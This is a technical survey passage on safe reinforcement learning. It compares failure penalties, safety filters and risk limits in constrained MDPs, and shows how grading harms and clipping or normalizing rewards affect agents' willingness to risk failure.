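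When travel time is the main difficulty, the bound on poor steps grows at least as fast as the fifth power of H_com, so doubling H_com multiplies the bound by at least 32. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound. In their experiments, ASE entered no unsafe states and took far fewer poor steps than the other safe learners.

They also assume that H_com grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, and give as an exception a line of cells where each move goes either way with probability 0.5. This example is wrong, because if such a line has a wall at one end, the agent needs n(n + 1) steps on average to cross n cells (30 for five cells), which is polynomial. The assumption fails when every available action is more likely to take the agent backwards than forwards, as with the robot that always tries to move left in the corridor.

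A strict returnability rule would forbid the agent to finish a task that ends in an absorbing goal, because the agent can't return from that goal. The designer can avoid this by sending the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, but not when it fails.

### Filters instead of penalties

Oh and colleagues separate safety from reward completely by using a safety filter, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent then never experiences a failure, so the designer doesn't have to set a penalty.

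The filter relies on the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent can remain forever, whatever random events occur. Irrecoverable states lie outside this set. A perfect filter replaces every action that could take the agent out of the set and leaves all other actions alone. The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that:

- the set is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it;
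- the rewards are bounded and discounted, and neither they nor the transitions change over time;
- a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.

Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the agent stays in the set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this kind also converges with the filter. A policy that is optimal with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

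The last result follows from the definition of a perfect filter. The filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without it. Any policy is safe once filtered, so it can't then earn more than the best safe policy.

In the corridor, a perfect filter would block the hatches, so the largest cost would be 1 instead of P, and the factor in the regret bound would fall from 79 (at P = 800) to 8.3. The filter depends only on the transitions and on which states count as failures, so one filter works for any number of tasks in the same environment.

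Oh and colleagues tested two filters in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, a car had to reach a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. They compared the filters with plain SAC and the constrained method CPO, using five random seeds per method.

| Method | Violations during training | Final return |
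|---|---|---|
| Filter that simulates the consequences of each action | None in either task | Equal to SAC on the goal task, higher on the circle task |
| Filter that uses a learned estimate of safety | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | Similar to SAC |
| SAC | Most on the circle task, second most on the goal task | The standard for comparison |
| CPO | Most on the goal task, second most on the circle task | Low after the same amount of training; similar to SAC after much longer |

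On the circle task, the simulating filter also made learning faster. Driving quickly near the wall earns more reward but often ends in a crash, and the filter kept the car from spending its training time on crashes.

The counts cover only the training of the task policy. Both filters rely on a fallback policy that Oh and colleagues had trained separately in a simulator, and any failures during that training don't appear in the results.

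A perfect filter is hard to obtain because exact methods don't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, and the car's sensors produce more than 40 numbers. The learned filter has no safety guarantee, which is why it let some violations through. The simulating filter accepts an action only if the fallback policy could then bring the car to a safe stop within a fixed time. This guarantees safety because a stationary car is safe, but it requires an accurate simulator at every step, and a machine that can't just stop would need some other state known to be safe. The simulating filter may also reject a safe action that a better fallback policy could have handled, so it isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, although this didn't reduce the return in these two tasks.

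The designer must also keep the filter in place after training. During training, an unsafe action has the same result as the safe action that replaces it, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one and may steer into a pillar if the filter is removed.

The theorem covers only environments where the agent can avoid failure with certainty. In the chain-walk with p = 0.1, both actions in s0 can lead to the unsafe state, so s0 lies outside the safe set and a filter has no safe action to substitute. A penalty above 2.11 still makes the agent choose the action that fails 10% of the time over the one that fails 90%.

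## Minimum risk, risk budgets and degrees of harm

If failure carries a penalty P, an agent that maximizes reward accepts an extra failure probability x whenever this gains it more than P · x in ordinary reward. With P = 100, the agent takes an extra 1% risk to gain two points but not to gain half a point.

A sufficient penalty is so large that no gain in ordinary reward available in the environment can outweigh even the smallest available increase in risk. Its size doesn't depend on how bad the failure is. Two robots with the same ordinary rewards and the same chances of failing get the same penalty, even if one can only dent itself and the other can injure people. A designer who uses such a penalty decides that any reduction in risk is worth whatever loss of ordinary reward it requires.

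### What the lowest risk costs

Minimizing risk sometimes reduces reward only slightly. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) studied a grid of 36 cells where the 11 cells along two edges count as failures. One goal is close to these cells and another is in the far corner, and 21% of moves go in a wrong direction. The policy with the highest discounted reward earned 0.46 on average, while the policy with the lowest risk earned 0.442, about 4% less.

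In the corridor where moving right can break the robot, the safest policy takes an unreasonable number of extra steps. A robot that always moves right breaks in only about 0.8% of trips. If a new robot is worth 10,000 steps, the safest policy takes more than 2,250 extra steps to avoid an expected loss worth less than 80 steps.

The safest policy can also be useless. Suppose a delivery robot can end its task by returning to its dock, which earns nothing and carries no risk. Each delivery earns 5, and one in 10,000 causes an accident. The robot delivers only if the penalty P is below 50,000, so any penalty large enough to guarantee the lowest risk keeps it in the dock. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method leads to very risk-averse policies.

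A designer who can express the harm in units of reward can use that amount as the penalty, without measuring the environment. But many designers would refuse to express the worst harms this way. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that might explode. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to account for an explosion that could kill people. They also object that a designer who picks a large negative reward doesn't know what risk will result. They would rather state the acceptable risk directly, since in their view people generally don't want to minimize risk.

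### Setting a limit instead

A constrained MDP adds a second signal alongside the reward. The signal is 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so its expected total is the failure probability. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest ordinary reward among those whose failure probability stays within a limit.

In state s0 of the chain-walk with p = 0.1, action a1 fails with probability 0.1 and action a2 with probability 0.9. If the agent chooses a2 with probability q and a1 otherwise, it fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8q, which reaches the limit of 0.3 at q = 0.25. The costs below leave out the penalty.

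| Choice in s0 | Failure probability | Expected ordinary cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 0.1 | 1.90 |
| a2 a quarter of the time | 0.3 | 1.48 |
| Always a2 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

No penalty makes the policy in the middle row the only optimal one. If the penalty is above 19/9 (about 2.11), the optimal policy always chooses a1, and if it is below, always a2. At exactly 19/9, failing adds as much to the total as going on to the goal, so every value of q gives the same expected total.

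*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why this happens in general. For any fixed penalty, some deterministic policy is optimal. So if the best policy within the limit has to randomize, even the right penalty can only make it tie with other policies, some of which exceed the limit. With one limit and a fixed starting state, the agent never has to randomize in more than one state. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that Q-learning and value iteration still can't find the solution, because they produce deterministic policies.

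More limits don't help, as an example from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows. An agent has to divide its time equally among three states to satisfy two limits, and no choice of weights makes the same policies optimal as the limits do. When both weights equal 1, the right policy is optimal, but so are others. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a wider class of problems and shows that no reward function that stays the same over time can express them.

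**Deterministic policies.** *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes that randomization is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving because it raises questions of accountability. In the chain-walk, the designer would have to explain why the agent deliberately took a 90% risk in a quarter of episodes. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable. The best deterministic policy within the limit of 0.3 is to choose a1 every time, and a penalty of 3 also produces this policy.

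In other tasks, a penalty can miss the best deterministic policy as well. Suppose an agent can take one of three routes:

- Route A fails with probability 0.1 and earns 0.
- Route B fails with probability 0.3 and earns 1.
- Route C fails with probability 0.9 and earns 8.

If the risk limit is 0.3 and the agent can't choose between routes at random, it should take route B. But no penalty makes route B optimal. Route A is optimal for any penalty above 10, and route C for any penalty below 10. At a penalty of 10, routes A and C are both worth −1, while route B is worth −2.

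Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem in deep learning. They minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Adding c · sin x to the objective gives a solution at one end of the range for every coefficient c, although the right answer lies in between.

A large enough penalty minimizes the risk from every state, but a limit on the risk averaged over starting states does not protect every state equally. Suppose the agent starts half its episodes in s0 and half in s2, from which it never fails. An average limit of 0.3 then allows a failure probability of 0.6 from s0, so the agent chooses a2 there 62.5% of the time. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this by applying the limit separately to each starting state they care about, but there may then be no single deterministic policy that is best for all of them.

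Methods such as TRPO-Lagrangian adjust the penalty P during training. Suppose each update changes P in proportion to the failure probability minus 0.3, and the agent always switches to the optimal policy for the current P. P rises under a2, where the difference is 0.6, and falls a third as fast under a1, where it is −0.2. The agent therefore uses a1 for about three updates out of four, and its average failure probability over training is 0.3. But its policy at any moment still fails either 10% or 90% of the time, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

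*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows similar swings in a simulation with one state and two actions, where the penalty changed more slowly than the policy. When the penalty changed faster than the policy, the policy slowly converged to the right mixture.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm first learns the policy with the lowest risk, then gradually gives ordinary reward more weight until the risk from some state exceeds the limit. A weight of ξ on reward has the same effect as an added penalty of 1/ξ if reward and risk have the same discount. On the grid, with a limit of 0.13, the algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, a penalty of about 1.56. The resulting policy lay between the safest and the most rewarding one and kept the risk within the limit from every cell that wasn't a failure. In the chain-walk, the algorithm would settle on a1.

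### Checking what a designer has promised

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes a designer more accountable. If a company promises at most one accident in 10,000 episodes, anyone with enough data can check the promise, and raising the limit visibly weakens that promise. Lowering a penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 may weaken safety just as much but can pass for routine tuning. Finding a penalty that gives a particular result is also laborious. In one example, where half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven training runs, while a constrained method could reach that target in one.

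They accept penalties for soft preferences, and admit that a model may satisfy a limit on its training data but break it on new data. Testing a strict limit is also slow, because an agent has to complete about 30,000 episodes without an accident before a designer can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one in 10,000.

A penalty can also give a checkable bound on the failure probability. As shown earlier, when no step earns a positive reward, the optimal policy's failure probability exceeds the lowest possible one by at most c_max · D_safe/P. In the chain-walk with p = 0.1, c_max is 1 and D_safe is 2, so a penalty of 10 guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The actual probability is 0.1, so the policy meets the bound but forgoes the ordinary reward it could have earned by using the rest of the allowed risk.

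### When the limit is zero

A limit of zero avoids most of these difficulties. The designer can impose it by deleting every action that leads to a state where failure is unavoidable. This leaves an ordinary MDP, in which some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can then replace the limit if:

- transitions are deterministic, and rewards are bounded and discounted;
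- the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever;
- once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed time T_f.

If the penalty for failure is above a certain threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much as the best policy that never fails. This holds even if the number of states is infinite.

The condition on T_f fails in a smooth model of a falling pole, because the time the pole takes to fall grows without limit as its starting position gets closer to the balance point. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models often predict longer delays than those observed in real machines, so the condition may still hold for the machine itself when it fails in the model.

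Their counterexample for positive risk limits has one safe state. The agent can stay, which earns 0, or leave, which earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. With γ = 0.1, leaving immediately has a discounted risk of 0.1. To keep the discounted risk within 0.01, they calculate that the agent should leave with probability 0.1. (If it can choose again at every step, the correct figure is 1/11.) A penalty of 10 makes leaving worth 1 − 0.1 · 10 = 0, the same as staying, so any probability of leaving is optimal, including 1. With a higher penalty the agent never leaves, and with a lower one it leaves at once.

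**Finding the threshold.** Massiani and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient penalty, but it requires T_f and the lowest value of any state from which failure is avoidable. They say designers often can't obtain these numbers, and that the formula is more useful for showing what makes the threshold large.

One of their examples is a robot crossing a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, loses nothing once it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off. Crossing takes 5 units and falling takes 1. Without discounting, a robot at the edge avoids a loss of 5 and gains 1 by falling, so the penalty must exceed 6 to deter it. Strong discounting raises this threshold because the penalty comes later and so counts for less, while moderate discounting lowers it, mainly by reducing the loss from the long crossing. If the weight of a reward falls to 37% after 0.2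 units of time, their formula gives a threshold of 59. If that takes 1.5 units, the threshold is 4.2.

The ordinary rewards matter just as much. Massiani and colleagues computed penalties for a simplified satellite that fails if it flies too low or too high, using γ = 0.6:

| Ordinary reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target height | Any positive number |
| 1 for being near the target height at any speed | 111 |
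| −1 for moving fast, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward is also positive for satellites moving too fast to avoid failure. The third penalizes a satellite for the speed and thrust it may need to stay safe. Rewards that are positive only in safe states, or negative only in irrecoverable ones, never raise the threshold.

Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to random environments where the agent can still be certain of avoiding failure. In environments where it can't be certain, they expect penalties to do harm and suggest a limit on risk instead. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use penalties in those environments. Their approach does lead to the lowest possible risk, so the disagreement is about whether the designer should want the risk to be that low. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for policies represented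 by neural networks.

### Several grades of harm

Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat all failures as equally bad, though they note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. For future work, they suggest multiplying the Minmax penalty by a weight for each kind of harm. The agent could then pass close to a hazard with a small weight but would take a longer, safer route around one with a large weight.

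These weights determine how much risk of one harm the agent will accept to reduce the risk of another. If the penalty is 100 for breaking a vase and 1,000 for hitting a baby, the agent will accept a one percentage point increase in the risk of hitting the baby whenever this lowers the risk of breaking the vase by more than 10 percentage points. Most designers would instead want a strict ranking, in which the agent first minimizes the risk of the worst harm, then the risk of the next worst, and considers the task last.

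A single reward can express such a ranking, but the penalties grow quickly. Suppose the agent can gain at most 10 in ordinary reward, and controllability is 0.1 for each grade of harm. This controllability means that, among policies equally good at avoiding everything worse, any policy that fails to minimize a harm raises that harm's probability by at least 0.1 above the minimum from some state. The penalty for mild harm must then exceed 10/0.1 = 100.

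By accepting a small risk of serious harm, the agent could avoid a mild harm that was otherwise certain, and so gain another 100. The penalty for serious harm must therefore exceed (10 + 100)/0.1 = 1,100. The same reasoning gives 11,100 for the worst harm.

| Harm | Most the agent can gain by risking it | Penalty if C = 0.1 | Penalty if C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Serious | 10 + the penalty for mild harm | 1,100 | 101,000 |
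| Worst | 10 + the penalty for serious harm | 11,100 | 10,101,000 |

This assumes that any harm ends the episode, so the agent can cause only one. If it could break 20 vases and carry on, the penalty for serious harm would have to exceed (10 + 20 · 100)/0.1 = 20,100. The length of the episode then matters again, because it limits how many vases the agent can break.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a strict ranking of rules into the reward of a simulated car. Avoiding a collision, for example, ranks above staying off the hard shoulder. The car can break several rules in one manoeuvre, so satisfying a rule has to earn more reward than satisfying all the lower rules together. The reward therefore multiplies a rule's weight by 2.01 for each step up the ranking, which gives the top rule of ten a weight of about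 1,080.

A factor just above 2 is enough because the planner treats the future as known, so a manoeuvre either satisfies a rule or breaks it. If manoeuvres changed the probability of breaking a rule by as little as 0.1, the factor would have to be about 11. Even with the smaller factor, the reward has many local maxima where an optimizer can get stuck. The planner therefore picks the best of 7,776 rough manoeuvres and then refines it.

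### Clipping and normalization

Training programs often rescale rewards before the agent learns from them, which can make a chosen penalty ineffective. Clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1 reduces penalties of 100, 1,100 and 11,100 all to 1. In the chain-walk with p = 0, a penalty of only 2.1 is sufficient, but clipping reduces even that to 1, and the optimal policy then fails every time.

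Veer and colleagues also squash each rule's score into a fixed range, but they do so before multiplying it by the rule's weight, so the ranking stays intact. A designer who needs clipping can likewise clip the ordinary rewards before adding the penalty.

Dividing all rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can make the task hard to learn. If the designer divides by 11,100 so that the worst penalty becomes 1, the task gain of 10 shrinks to 0.0009. A neural network whose value estimates are off by 0.001 could then miss this gain completely.

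Some programs divide each reward by the standard deviation of recent rewards and then clip the result. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and the agent causes the worst harm once in 10,000 steps. The standard deviation is then about 111, so penalties of 1,100 and 11,100 become 9.9 and 100. If the program clips at 10, the two harms receive almost the same penalty and their ranking is effectively lost. As failures become rarer, the standard deviation falls and clipping reduces the penalties further.

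Subtracting the average reward is worse in a task that must end. In this example the average is about −2.1, so subtracting it raises the reward for an ordinary step from −1 to about 1.1, and the agent does better by never finishing.

A designer can avoid these problems by estimating each risk separately. The algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki learns one set of estimates for ordinary reward and another for the probability of failure, and combines them only to choose an action. With a separate probability for each grade of harm, the agent could first compare actions by their risk of the worst harm and use the next grade only to break ties. No estimate of risk would need to exceed 1, however many grades there were. The designer would still have to decide how close two estimates must be to count as a tie. That margin has to be larger than the errors in the estimates but smaller than any real difference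 in risk between actions, which is hard to arrange when the agent has little control over whether it fails.
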